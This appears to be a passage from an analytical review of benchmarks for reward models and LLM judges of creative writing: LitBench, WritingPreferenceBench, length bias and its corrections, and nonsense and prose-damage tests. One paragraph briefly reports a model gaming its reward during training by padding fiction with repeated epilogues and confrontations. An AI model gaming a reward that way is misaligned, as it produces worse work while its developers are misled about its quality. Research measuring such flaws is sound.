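Both versions treat the study as validation, but the result is weaker than that suggests. The reward model's best and worst of 64 stories should be the easiest to tell apart, yet more than four in ten answers disagreed with its ranking. With 400 to 520 answers, the margin of error would be about 4.5 points if the answers were independent, but it is wider because they came from only 46 people looking at 40 pairs. People probably do prefer the stories the model scores higher, but only slightly. Some drop from 78% is unsurprising, because stories by two closely related models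 differ less in quality than stories by thousands of different people. But the reward model would have to rank these more similar stories if it were used for training.

In an appendix to the 2026 version, Fein and colleagues report weaker results for their best reward model on five other sets of writing pairs, which consist largely of machine-written texts and edited drafts. It scored 66.8% on one set of 301 pairs, and 47.2%, 47.8%, 50.2% and 53.8% on the other four. The 53.8% is slightly better than chance, given that set's 1,959 pairs, and the other three scores are indistinguishable from chance. The 78% is therefore a good estimate of how well the model predicts votes on r/WritingPrompts, but not of how well it judges writing in general.

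### WritingPreferenceBench and its annotators

WritingPreferenceBench, the dataset introduced in *Beyond Correctness*, uses trained annotators instead of anonymous voters, and machine-written texts instead of human stories. It has 1,800 pairs, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. Two creative-writing instructors drafted a short brief for each of 51 kinds of writing, and Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the briefs into full prompts. Both instructors had to approve every prompt, which took several rounds of revision for some. One prompt asks for a story about a young person who goes upstairs to confront a neighbour over a strange rhythmic noise and discovers a poignant reason for it.

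Twenty language models then wrote five responses to every prompt. An automatic screen discarded about 15% of them for serious grammatical errors, factual mistakes or ignoring the prompt.

Ying and colleagues hired eleven annotators through a professional service, four for English and seven for Chinese. Candidates had to critique sample texts and show knowledge of a range of genres. Those who passed had eight hours of training, which included scoring 50 practice texts and discussing their disagreements. They scored each response from 0 to 3, where 1 meant formulaic, 2 competent but predictable, and 3 creative enough to publish. The guidelines for fiction covered pacing, character consistency and foreshadowing. These are all aspects of narrative substance, but each text got only one overall score, so the data can't show which aspects a grader misses.

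The researchers required two of three annotators to agree and a gap of at least one point, and they checked pairs for confounding factors such as a large difference in length. They overstate the result when they describe it as a test of taste alone, with correctness and length held equal. The winning English texts average 1,450 words and the losing ones 840, and the scoring guide allows a 1 for plain failures, such as writing in the wrong language. The gap in scores is also wide, with the English winners averaging 2.9 and the losers 1.6 on the scale from 0 to 3.

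### One model behind the headline

Scalar reward models averaged 52.7% accuracy, while generative reward models that write out their reasoning reached 81.8%. Ying and colleagues conclude that judging taste requires written reasoning.

| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
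| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | scalar | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | scalar | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | scalar | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| AceMath-7B | scalar | 46.8% | 53.5% |

The 81.8% score comes from only one model in one language. The other two generative models also write out their reasoning, but they scored between 50% and 63%. In English, the better of the two did no better than RM-Mistral-7B, a scalar model. Writing out reasoning therefore can't explain the gap between 81.8% and 62.5%, because both models do it.

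The 81.8% figure may itself be unreliable. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report 59.8% for the same model, apparently from their own run on the English pairs. They were promoting a rival grader, which scored 63.2%, so they had some interest in the baseline scoring low. But their figure for RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B, 57.4%, is within a percentage point of the one originally reported, and a mistake in their set-up would probably have affected both models' scores.

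The original paper is also inconsistent about this model. Its text gives 64.5% as the best Chinese score of any generative reward model, but its table lists this model at 73.3%. The table also lists the model at 85.9% on English scriptwriting, a category that has 23 pairs, judging by the other scores. Nineteen correct out of 23 is 82.6% and twenty is 87.0%, so a single pass over those pairs cannot produce 85.9%. Until somebody reproduces the result, about 60% is the safer figure.

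The average for scalar models is also doubtful because it probably includes a copying error. AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B have the same English score in seven of eight genres, and in the eighth they differ by exactly one point (48.0% against 49.0%). Two unrelated models are unlikely to match this closely by chance. Removing one of the rows would raise the average only from 52.7% to 53.5%.

The choice of models matters more than the slip. None of the four scalar models was trained for fiction, and one of them, AceMath, is a reward model for mathematics. LitBench's scalar model was trained for fiction and reached 78% on the kind of story it was trained on. The 52.7% is therefore evidence that general-purpose reward models transfer badly to creative writing, but only weak evidence about scalar models as a type. Ying and colleagues also call the scalar results indistinguishable from chance,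 which is wrong for RM-Mistral-7B. It scored 62.6% on 1,200 pairs, almost nine standard errors (of 1.4 points each) above the 50% expected from guessing.

### Accuracy by genre

Fiction is one of eight broad genres in WritingPreferenceBench. The others include product manuals, slogans and meeting minutes, so an overall score of 54% may be a poor guide to accuracy on stories. Ying and colleagues publish accuracy by genre but not the number of pairs in each. These numbers can be inferred from the scores. For example, 17.4% in scriptwriting fits 4 correct out of 23, and the other judges' scores must fit the same total. The inferred counts add up to exactly 1,200 and 600. The means below use the published scores of the fourteen LLM judges, all models from 2025 or earlier.

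| Genre | English pairs (inferred) | Judges' mean | Chinese pairs (inferred) | Judges' mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 321 | 53.2% | 172 | 65.7% |
| Functional documents | 242 | 61.7% | 107 | 46.5% |
| Promotional writing | 227 | 59.6% | 118 | 37.5% |
| Humour and internet subculture | 205 | 48.9% | 109 | 45.3% |
| Non-fiction | 128 | 56.1% | 59 | 61.2% |
| Role-playing | 29 | 49.8% | 13 | 46.7% |
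| Poetry | 25 | 64.7% | 11 | 55.9% |
| Scriptwriting | 23 | 32.4% | 11 | 62.3% |

Ying and colleagues make much of how unstable the graders are. AceMath, for instance, scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing, which they call a catastrophic failure. But 18.2% is 2 correct out of 11. A 95% confidence interval for a proportion $\hat p$ measured on $n$ pairs, by Wilson's method, is

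$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

With $\hat p = 2/11$ and $n = 11$, this comes to $(0.356 \pm 0.287)/1.349$, or 5% to 48%. The same calculation for role-playing, 8 out of 13, gives 36% to 82%. The two ranges overlap, even though this was one of the largest differences in the table.

Sampling noise generally accounts for much of the spread across genres. With these sample sizes, a judge that had a 50% chance of being right in every genre would still have a standard deviation of about 10 points across its eight Chinese scores and about 7 across its English ones. The real judges' standard deviations averaged 11.0 points in Chinese and 10.6 in English, so the Chinese spread is close to what chance alone would produce, while the English spread is larger.

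Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 80.2% of the Chinese fiction pairs and 44.9% of the promotional ones. Each genre had more than 100 pairs, so chance doesn't explain the 35-point gap.

The table supports a different verdict on LLM judges when only the fiction results are considered. On Chinese fiction, the average judge was correct on about two-thirds of pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro reached about 80%. On English fiction, the average was only 53%, though Doubao-1.5-Pro reached 71.0%. Both judges were also among the twenty models that wrote the texts, so a bias toward their own writing may have raised or lowered their scores.

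### Judges that score below chance

OpenAI's o3 agreed with the annotators on 42.0% of the 600 Chinese pairs. Random guessing would score this low less than once in ten thousand attempts. This suggests that o3's preferences were consistent but differed from the annotators'.

On Chinese fiction, o3 was right 50.6% of the time, which looks like guessing. Its deficit comes mostly from promotional writing (28.0%) and functional documents (36.5%). All fourteen judges scored below 50% on Chinese promotional writing, so they shared a preference that differed from the annotators'.

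On English fiction, four judges picked the story that people had ranked lower in more than half of the pairs. DeepSeek-R1 scored 40.8%, ByteDance-Seed-1.6 41.1%, Qwen-3-235B 43.0% and Doubao-1.6-flash 43.6%, all significantly below chance with about 321 pairs. On Chinese fiction, the same four scored between 59.9% and 62.2%. One possible explanation is that only four people scored the English texts, so the English labels represent the taste of a very small group.

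A judge that favors whichever text comes first could also score below 50% if the losing text came first more often. Ying and colleagues don't mention showing each pair in both orders, so there is some doubt about the exact figures. But this bias can't easily explain why one judge scores far above chance in one genre and far below it in another, unless the order also varied by genre.

### Newer judges on the same pairs

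Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, did show the judges each pair in both orders. They tested newer models on a sample of 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench, English and Chinese together, and averaged accuracy over the two orders. The last column shows how often each judge's preference changed with the order.

| Judge | Accuracy | Changed its choice |
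|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 63.9% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 61.6% | 16.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 78.7% |

With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 6 points, too wide to rank most of these judges. Still, none of the newer models came close to LitBench's 73%, and Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model from 2025, scored highest. Giving the judges a rubric changed little, except that GPT-5.2 rose to 57.2%. The paper dates from June 2026, so models released since then may do better.

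Similar scores can hide quite different judges. When a judge changes its choice with the order, it is right once and wrong once, and the pair adds half a point. If $a$ is its accuracy and $i$ the share of pairs on which it changes its choice, then its accuracy on the remaining pairs is

$$c = \frac{a - i/2}{1 - i}$$

DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right on $(0.584 - 0.31)/0.38$, or 72%, of the pairs where it kept its choice when the texts switched places. Kimi-K2.6 was right on about 57% of such pairs. DeepSeek's model mostly followed the order of the texts and kept its choice on only a minority of pairs, while Kimi's model kept its choice on nearly all of them. A developer can improve a judge like DeepSeek's by asking twice and discarding conflicting answers, but this leaves most pairs without a verdict. Asking Kimi's model twice would gain very little.

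### Why the benchmarks disagree about judges

DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.0% on LitBench and 49.3% on the English half of WritingPreferenceBench, while o4-mini scored 70.0% and 56.6%. Since the same judges scored lower on WritingPreferenceBench, the gap between the two benchmarks can't come from testing weaker judges.

Mixed genres don't explain it either, at least in English, where DeepSeek-R1 got 40.8% and o4-mini 55.5% on fiction alone. The mixture matters much more in Chinese, where the judges averaged 65.7% on fiction, not far below LitBench levels, and promotional writing lowers the overall score.

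The remaining possible explanations are the texts and the labels. People wrote LitBench's stories, while language models wrote all of WritingPreferenceBench's. Machine-written texts may be similar in the ways that affect judges' choices, even when annotators see a clear difference in quality. LitBench's reward model also lost most of its accuracy on machine-written text, which fits this explanation.

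The labels may matter just as much. Votes on a popular forum reflect a broad taste that appears often in language models' training data. Some of the judges may even have been trained on the test threads, since the stories were public from 2023. Three trained annotators with a scoring guide have a narrower taste, and a short prompt asking about creativity, style and emotional resonance conveys little of it to a judge. Fein and colleagues also chose their prompts by accuracy on similar pairs, whereas Ying and colleagues used one standard prompt.

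No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. Having the WritingPreferenceBench annotators score a few hundred LitBench pairs would separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the texts, and would cost much less than building either benchmark.

### Does written reasoning help a grader?

Fein and colleagues found that training their generative reward model to write its reasoning before the verdict lowered its score from about 78% to 72%, although the figure rose to 74% with larger models. Ying and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, based mainly on the doubtful 81.8% figure.

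The drop on LitBench may have more to do with the training data than with reasoning. The training examples contained rationales from GPT-4.1, which scored only 70.2% as a judge on the same benchmark. A model that learns to imitate these rationales may well learn to make the same choices as GPT-4.1, and the trained model's 72% is close to GPT-4.1's score. A fair test would reward the model for any reasoning that leads to the right verdict, without making it copy another model's explanations.

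Closer comparisons find that reasoning has small effects. Chen and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B with its thinking mode on and off, and thinking added 2.3 points on the creative-writing pairs, well within the margin of error. It lowered the average across all their tasks, most of which didn't involve fiction. On LitBench, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 beat DeepSeek-V3 by one point. Among the judges in WritingPreferenceBench, Ying and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.08) between reasoning ability and accuracy, which fits poorly with their argument for having reward models write out their reasoning.

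Scalar models did better than generative ones on the writing tasks in *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models adapt to different preferences. A scalar model from the Skywork series scored 67.7%, and a generative verifier scored 62.4%. The verifier did better on reasoning tasks, at 65.7%. *RMGAP* suggests that length may explain the difference, because the writing responses average 1,454 tokens and their varied format and phrasing may distract a model that has to comment on them.

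What a judge reasons about may matter more than whether it reasons at all. Fein and colleagues found that judges' verdicts on LitBench were correct 14.8 percentage points more often when their explanations discussed the plot. Most other features of the explanations had little relation to accuracy. The link with plot is only a correlation, and it could arise because some pairs have an obvious difference in plot that is easy both to mention and to judge. A simple test would be to tell a judge to compare the two plots before it answers and see whether its accuracy rises on the same pairs.

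## What length does to the score

When Fein and colleagues first paired the stories in LitBench, the preferred story was the longer one in 65.25% of pairs, so always choosing the longer story would have picked the winner that often. On the final pairs, which they balanced for length, the same rule would be right 50% of the time.

### How length gets into a reward model

Length can lower the Bradley–Terry loss just by tending to accompany the preferred story. Imagine a reward model that notices only length and scores the longer story higher by a fixed gap $g$. On the unbalanced pairs its average loss is

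$$\mathcal{L}(g) = -0.6525 \log \sigma(g) - 0.3475 \log \sigma(-g)$$

When the gap $g$ is 0, the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. The loss is lowest, about 0.646, when $g = \log(0.6525/0.3475)$, about 0.63, so training pushes the model towards that gap. On balanced pairs, both weights are 0.5 and the best gap is 0, so knowing which story is longer doesn't lower the loss.

A real reward model also learns other properties, and length then adds a bonus to the score. Suppose a short story's wit makes its score 0.4 higher than a longer story's, which the formula converts into a 60% chance of being preferred. If the longer story gets a length bonus of 0.63, the short story's score is 0.23 lower and its chance drops to 44%.

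The way LitBench selects pairs may have inflated the 65.25%, so the figure doesn't necessarily mean that Reddit's readers like long stories. LitBench includes only pairs in which the winner was posted later, and long stories take longer to write. If longer replies to a prompt tend to arrive later, this rule would select longer winners even if voters didn't care about length. Counting how often the winner is longer before the rule is applied would show whether the rule added a length bias.

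### What balancing did in LitBench

Fein and colleagues grouped the pairs into 100 buckets by difference in length, then deleted pairs until the distribution was symmetrical. For every pair whose winner was about 200 words longer, for example, roughly one remained whose winner was about 200 words shorter. This is stricter than balancing only the total numbers of longer and shorter winners, because a grader could then still score well by following length only when the difference was large.

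The method keeps at most 69.5% of the pairs, because the shorter story won in only 34.75% of them. It also can't remove a preference for a particular length. If readers liked stories of about 600 words, they would choose the longer story when the two had 300 and 500 words, and the shorter one when they had 700 and 900. These pairs cancel out in the histogram, but a grader that favoured 600 words would still get both right.

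To test their filters, Fein and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter reward model on 1.03 million story pairs that followed the timing rule but were not filtered by length. Its accuracy levelled off at about 70% on the balanced test set, and it scored the longer story much higher in most cases.

They don't say how large a majority "most cases" was, but a short calculation shows what such a preference can hide. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy when the winner is the longer story and $b$ its accuracy when the winner is the shorter one. On balanced pairs,

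$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{a + b}{2}, \qquad \text{share of longer stories picked} = \frac{a + (1 - b)}{2}$$

If the model picked the longer story 70% of the time, $a$ would be 0.9 and $b$ would be 0.5. It would be right 90% of the time when the better story was longer, but no better than chance when the better story was shorter. On the unbalanced pairs, it would score $0.6525 \times 0.9 + 0.3475 \times 0.5$, or about 76%. A developer who tested it on those pairs would overestimate its accuracy by six points and could miss its poor accuracy when the better story is shorter.

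The ablation shows that unbalanced data can produce a length-biased grader, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy the length filter adds. LitBench's best scalar model, with a reported accuracy of 78%, is eight times larger than the one in the ablation. The unfiltered training set was also more than twenty times the size of the final one and apparently included stories with fewer than ten upvotes. A clean comparison would train the same model on two sets of equal size, one with the length filter and one without, and keep everything else the same.

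### How closely WritingPreferenceBench matches length

The published statistics don't support the claim that the pairs in WritingPreferenceBench are "length-matched". *Beyond Correctness* makes this claim, and Chen and colleagues repeat it for the 263 pairs they used.

| | Preferred texts | Rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| English, mean words | 1,450.3 | 839.9 |
| English, standard deviation | 1,801.9 | 593.4 |
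| English, median words | 961.5 | 792.0 |
| Chinese, mean words | 1,873.5 | 1,458.3 |
| Chinese, standard deviation | 1,967.5 | 1,311.0 |
| Chinese, median words | 1,340.5 | 1,218.5 |

The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, so some preferred texts must be more than 70% longer than the texts they beat. If none were more than 20% longer, the preferred texts would average at most 1,008 words. Ying and colleagues give no threshold for their length check, but it must have been loose.

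The medians are much closer, with the English one only 21% higher for preferred texts, so most of the gap in means comes from a minority of very long preferred texts. Ying and colleagues read the wider spread as a sign of creativity, on the theory that mediocre writing converges on a formula while good writing varies in length. A more ordinary explanation is that some prompts set a minimum length, such as 800 words for an essay, and the annotators' guidelines told them to check word counts. Another is that the twenty models that wrote the texts probably differed in both skill and typical length, so a long text may often have come from a stronger model.

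A mean doesn't show how often the preferred text was the longer one. If it was longer in 60% of the English pairs, always picking the longer text would beat the average LLM judge, which scored 55.5% on them. If the share was close to half, the length of the preferred texts would matter much less. Anyone with the dataset could calculate this share, and every benchmark of preference pairs should publish it beside its accuracy scores.

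### Correcting the score for length

Researchers knew about length bias well before anyone built benchmarks for story graders. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites 2024 work that found longer responses over-represented among the preferred answers in preference datasets. It also cites an analysis of a large public chatbot voting site, where length was a dominant influence among stylistic features.

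AlpacaEval, an automatic leaderboard for chatbots, introduced a length-controlled win rate in 2024. The method fits a statistical model to a judge's verdicts and then asks what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long. In simplified form,

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(q + \beta \, \Delta L)$$

where $\Delta L$ is the difference in length, $\beta$ is the judge's estimated response to it and $q$ is everything else that separates the two systems. The corrected win rate is $\sigma(q)$. If $q$ is 0.1 and the length term contributes 0.3, the raw win rate is 60% and the corrected one 52%.

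Adding 400 words probably helps a 100-word story more than a 1,500-word one, so a straight line poorly describes the relation between a story's length and its score. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) addresses this problem for reward models in general by training a small additional model to learn the shape of the relation.

The correction doesn't account for why length and preference go together. If longer stories win because they develop their characters, $\beta$ includes the benefit of that development, and setting the length difference to zero removes it along with any bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports a 2025 finding by Bu and colleagues that illustrates this problem. Balancing the training data by length made reward models less sensitive to length but also lowered their overall accuracy. On prompts where people favoured the longer response, the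 failure rate more than doubled.

### Padding an answer without improving it

A direct test of length bias changes only a text's length. Most of the controlled experiments use factual or mathematical answers, so they show which errors graders can make but not how often graders make them with stories.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions that people had asked chatbots and had GPT-4o rewrite the answer to each to be wordier. GPT-4o then rewrote each wordy answer into a plain one, so both versions had passed through the same model and its style couldn't favour either. Four reward models and three LLM judges compared the two rewrites and chose the wordier one about 60% of the time. Length was one of the two features on which the LLM judges' choices differed most from people's.

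The rewriting sometimes changed the content. In one example, a sentence about the benefits of exercise becomes a longer one that adds jogging, cycling, a daily target of 30 minutes and the stress hormone cortisol. A reader could reasonably prefer the longer version for its extra information, so the comparison with human judgments matters more than the 60%.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using school mathematics, where length doesn't change whether an answer is correct. They gave five reward models correct answers averaging 171 words, incorrect answers averaging 184, and padded correct answers averaging 477. An older model did no better than chance when choosing between the two short answers. It chose the padded correct answer over the incorrect one most of the time, so its bias toward length looked like an improvement in accuracy.

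Several newer reward models sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one, after their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for wordiness. We therefore can't assume that a reward model favours long stories. A recent one might mark down a slow story because of its length.

*One Bias After Another* also describes a correction inside the model. The researchers averaged the hidden states for padded answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction $\mathbf{p}$ that represents wordiness. They then removed that component from each hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ before the model calculated its score:

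$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p} \cdot \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

The correction significantly reduced the length effect without making the models worse at judging ordinary answers. Applying it to fiction would require pairs of stories in which the longer version only adds padding. If the longer versions also had richer characters, the correction would weaken the models' response to character.

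LLM judges in other fields still seem to reward length. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that doubling a response's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the judges' rankings on one dataset. This estimate is based on answers to the same question and adjusts for which model wrote them, but the longer answers may also have been more complete.

The nearest evidence from fiction comes from *What Comes Next?* (2026), which looked at children's fairy tales. It found that a system built around a large vision-language model added unnecessary scene details and explanations to a terse style of storytelling. LLM judges gave the system's text high scores, but its BERTScore, which measures closeness in meaning to a reference text, was only slightly better than those of rival systems. This fits a bias towards wordiness, but the evidence is weak because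 BERTScore may penalise a text for being longer than the reference even when the additions are good.

### When a longer story deserves its score

A story needs space to show what a character wants, put that desire under pressure and make the change believable. It also needs space for pacing, such as a quiet scene that delays a confrontation. LitBench's stories average 550 words, and at that length an extra 300 words could be the difference between an anecdote and a plot. Longer stories could therefore be getting some of their extra votes because they are better. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) makes a similar argument about long-form writing in general. Its rejected texts were more often short, but it argues that this preference for longer texts isn't necessarily a bias, because detail matters in long-form writing.

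Studies give little sign that human readers prefer length for its own sake. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), people compared stories from a newly trained model with those from a baseline, and the new model's longer stories did not win significantly more or less often than its shorter ones ($z = -1.01$). The paper treats this as confirmation that its annotators had no length preference, but a non-significant result cannot establish that. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) measured word count and several other surface features in 60 pairs of stories. Readers' preferences correlated most strongly with sentence length (−0.59, favoring shorter sentences), and this correlation came mainly from the pairs written by GPT models.

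Both studies used machine-written stories, in which extra length may add less than it does in a story by a person. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists the forms that padding took in one model's fiction during training, none of which gives a character room to develop. They include repeated epilogues and a series of confrontations with the same outcome.

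Making the weaker text longer doesn't separate the two explanations either. *JudgmentBench* (2026) tried something similar with human judges. The better output was longer in 99.3% of its original comparisons, so the researchers generated new outputs that reversed which was longer. They concede that the result can't isolate length bias, because a longer output may contain more useful analysis and generating a new text can change its quality.

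The separation requires an experiment that varies length and substance independently. Take a story that turns on one scene, such as the scene in which a daughter finds out why her father stopped writing to her, and prepare four versions:

| | Turning scene included | Turning scene removed |
|---|---|---|
| 600 words | A | B |
| 900 words | C | D |

Version C is A plus 300 words of redundant description. B and D are A and C with the turning point replaced by equally polished material that explains nothing. Comparing A with C measures the effect of length when the substance is the same, and comparing A with B measures the effect of substance at a fixed length. Comparing A with D is the most revealing, because a grader that scores D above A is rewarding length at the expense of plot.

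Readers must judge the same four versions without knowing how they differ. Padding usually damages the pacing, so a good grader should score C below A, and only the readers can show how far below. Length bias is then the difference between the grader's response to padding and theirs. If $G$ and $H$ are the grader's and the readers' scores, put on a common scale, then

$$\text{length bias} = (G_C - G_A) - (H_C - H_A)$$

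A fifth version would test whether a preference for longer stories is justified. It would extend A to 900 words with a new scene that deepens the daughter's change. *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (2026) used a comparable design on chatbot answers, adding irrelevant text, repeated text or new relevant text. Its automatic score rose much more for the new relevant text than for the others. A story grader's preference for longer stories would be justified if both the grader and readers gave A a higher score with the new scene but not with the padding.

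## Experiments that alter the text, its label or its sense

When an experimenter edits a text and the grader's score changes consistently, the edit caused the change. Comparing unaltered stories can't show what caused a difference in scores, because good stories differ from bad ones in many ways at once. Edits have the same problem to a lesser degree, since replacing a plain word with a rare one may also alter the rhythm or the meaning. The experimenter then has to work out which of these changes affected the score.

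### High marks for nonsense

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, asked OpenAI's GPT models to rate the literary quality of short texts out of ten. He began with a deliberately flat one: "The man walked down the street. It was raining. He saw a surveillance camera." He then wrote variants packed with words from particular categories, including body parts, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and repeated the ratings many times. The most extreme variants mean almost nothing, such as one that opens with "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash" and ends with photons whispering prayers.

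OpenAI's models from GPT-5, released in August 2025, to GPT-5.4 consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with their reasoning features switched on. The news agency AFP described the tests in March 2026, before the work had been peer-reviewed, in The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*. AFP gives neither average scores nor the number of runs, so readers can't tell from its account how large the effect was.

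It also doesn't separate the categories of words. The noir variants come close to testing genre convention directly, because they add genre signals to a scene without adding events. If noir words alone raised the score, the models were rewarding genre signals. If only the strangest variants scored well, rare vocabulary is a more likely cause.

A high score for nonsense is weaker evidence against a grader when the alternative is three flat statements about a man in the rain, since a human reader might also give those a 2. A better comparison would keep the ornate words and remove only the sense. For example, shuffling the nouns in the invented sentence "Rain ran down the man's spine, and the camera turned its lens to follow him" gives "Spine ran down the camera's man, and the lens turned its rain to follow him." The two sentences have the same words and grammar, so if a grader scores them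 equally, its scores don't reflect what the sentences mean.

The problem extends beyond literary taste. Heilig also added nonsense to arguments, and it could make the models judge them more or less favorably.

Repeating his tests has become harder. After he published a similar experiment in August 2025, he noticed GPT labelling some of his phrases a "literary experiment", which suggested to him that someone at OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognise them. A later model might also have learned the phrases from his published work during training. If a model now gives those phrases a low score, it may only have learned to recognise them, so further tests need freshly written nonsense.

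### Simplifying famous prose

Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, worked in the opposite direction, damaging admired prose. The main grader was DeepSeek R1, which writes out its reasoning, so Moëll could compare the qualities praised there with the ones that affected its scores.

The first part of the study used 30 texts in six quality tiers: openings of literary novels, prestigious magazine journalism, news reports, blogs, social media posts and anonymous forum posts. R1 put 24 of the 30 in the right tier. The tiers are kinds of publication, so R1 could do much of this by recognising formats. For example, a forum post that starts each line with ">" is easy to identify, whatever its quality.

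R1's scores did not simply rise with reading difficulty, however. The news reports had the highest reading level, grade 12.2 compared with 7.2 for the novels, but R1 scored the reports about 6 out of 10 and the novels 8 to 10. Its reasoning described good writing as intentional and often praised "precise vocabulary".

Moëll tested whether vocabulary affected the scores by taking passages from five famous novels and writing six damaged versions of each. In the opening of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, for example, the version with simpler vocabulary replaced "spiteful" with "mean" and "venom" with "anger". The table shows how many points out of ten each kind of damage took off the score, averaged over five runs with R1 and in a single run with a second model, Qwen's QwQ.

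| Damage | Points lost, DeepSeek R1 | Points lost, QwQ |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler vocabulary | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Imagery removed | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Varied sentences made short and uniform | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| Voice made generic | 2.34 | 4.50 |
| Complex sentences broken up | 2.78 | 3.20 |
| All of these together | 5.64 | 3.80 |

R1's reasoning praised vocabulary, but simplifying the vocabulary barely changed its scores. They didn't change in the first run and fell by 0.41 points in the five later runs. This is evidence against the simplest account of surface bias, in which a grader adds points for fancy words. It is also a reason to distrust a grader's explanation of its own score.

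The ranking of the other kinds of damage is less certain. Moëll's significance tests appear to treat five ratings of each of five passages as 25 independent results, but repeated ratings of the same passage are little evidence of how R1 would rate a different one. Individual authors also affect the averages heavily. Breaking up the sentences lowered the score of F. Scott Fitzgerald's passage by 6.2 points, and without that passage the average loss falls from 2.78 to about 1.9. Making the voice generic lowered Virginia Woolf's score by 5.7 points and George Orwell's by only 0.4.

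The edits also differed in severity. Making the voice generic means rewriting the whole passage, while simplifying the vocabulary can mean replacing a few words. A fair comparison would need versions that readers consider equally damaged.

In its reasoning, R1 also named the author or title for four of the five literary openings, including *Beloved*, which is still easy to recognise from "124 was mean". Such recognition may have kept the scores high. To test this, Moëll wrote imitations of five authors' styles, which scored 1.5 points lower than the originals on average. Moëll concedes that the imitations were also worse, so the gap can't be attributed to fame alone. Recognition can't have fully protected the scores, because the versions with every kind of damage lost more than half their points.

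Moëll uses "structure" to mean sentence structure, so the study compares two surface features. R1 responded more to elaborate syntax than to rare words. None of the edits changed what happens in a story or why.

These results are compatible with Heilig's. His variants changed the syntax and imagery as well as the words, and he added ornament to a plain text, whereas Moëll removed a little from ornate texts. They also tested models from different companies. Running both kinds of edit on the same models, with unpublished prose that no model could recognise, would show whether the results still differ.

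### Finding the phrase that doesn't fit

A score for a whole passage doesn't show whether the grader noticed a particular bad phrase. For *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) therefore had 26 professional writers read short passages closely and judge individual expressions. Fifty passages came from *New Yorker* fiction, 50 from the open OLMo models, and ten from GPT-5 and Claude 4.1. The writers decided whether each expression made sense on its own, whether it made sense in context, and whether it was novel.

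"He tended at cloud finger" fails the test of whether a phrase makes sense on its own. The test of whether a phrase makes sense in context is broader, because a phrase can also fail it by being contradictory or just sounding odd where it is. One writer rejected GPT-5's description of blessings said "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", which is grammatical and novel but didn't fit its passage.

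Saakyan and colleagues then asked models to extract either the novel expressions or the ones that didn't fit. They scored the answers by F1, which combines precision, the share of the model's choices that experts had marked, with recall, the share of the experts' marks that the model found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose the experts marked 10 expressions and a model lists 14, of which 5 match. Precision is 5/14, recall is 5/10, and F1 is 0.42, or 42 on the researchers' scale of 0 to 100. If the experts marked 7 and the model lists 8 with one match, F1 is 13. GPT-5 scored close to these examples, with 41.3 for novel expressions and 13.5 for those that didn't fit. The other leading models of 2025 did about as well, and all of them scored below 20 on the second task.

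These scores suggest that models detect striking language much more readily than they detect when it fails. If the same is true when they grade whole stories, they could reward a strained metaphor for its novelty without penalising it for being out of place, which would help to explain Heilig's results.

The low F1 scores make GPT-5 look weaker than it was, though. Random guessing scored 9.6 on novel expressions and 2.3 on expressions that didn't fit, so GPT-5 scored about four times as high as chance on the first task and six times as high on the second.

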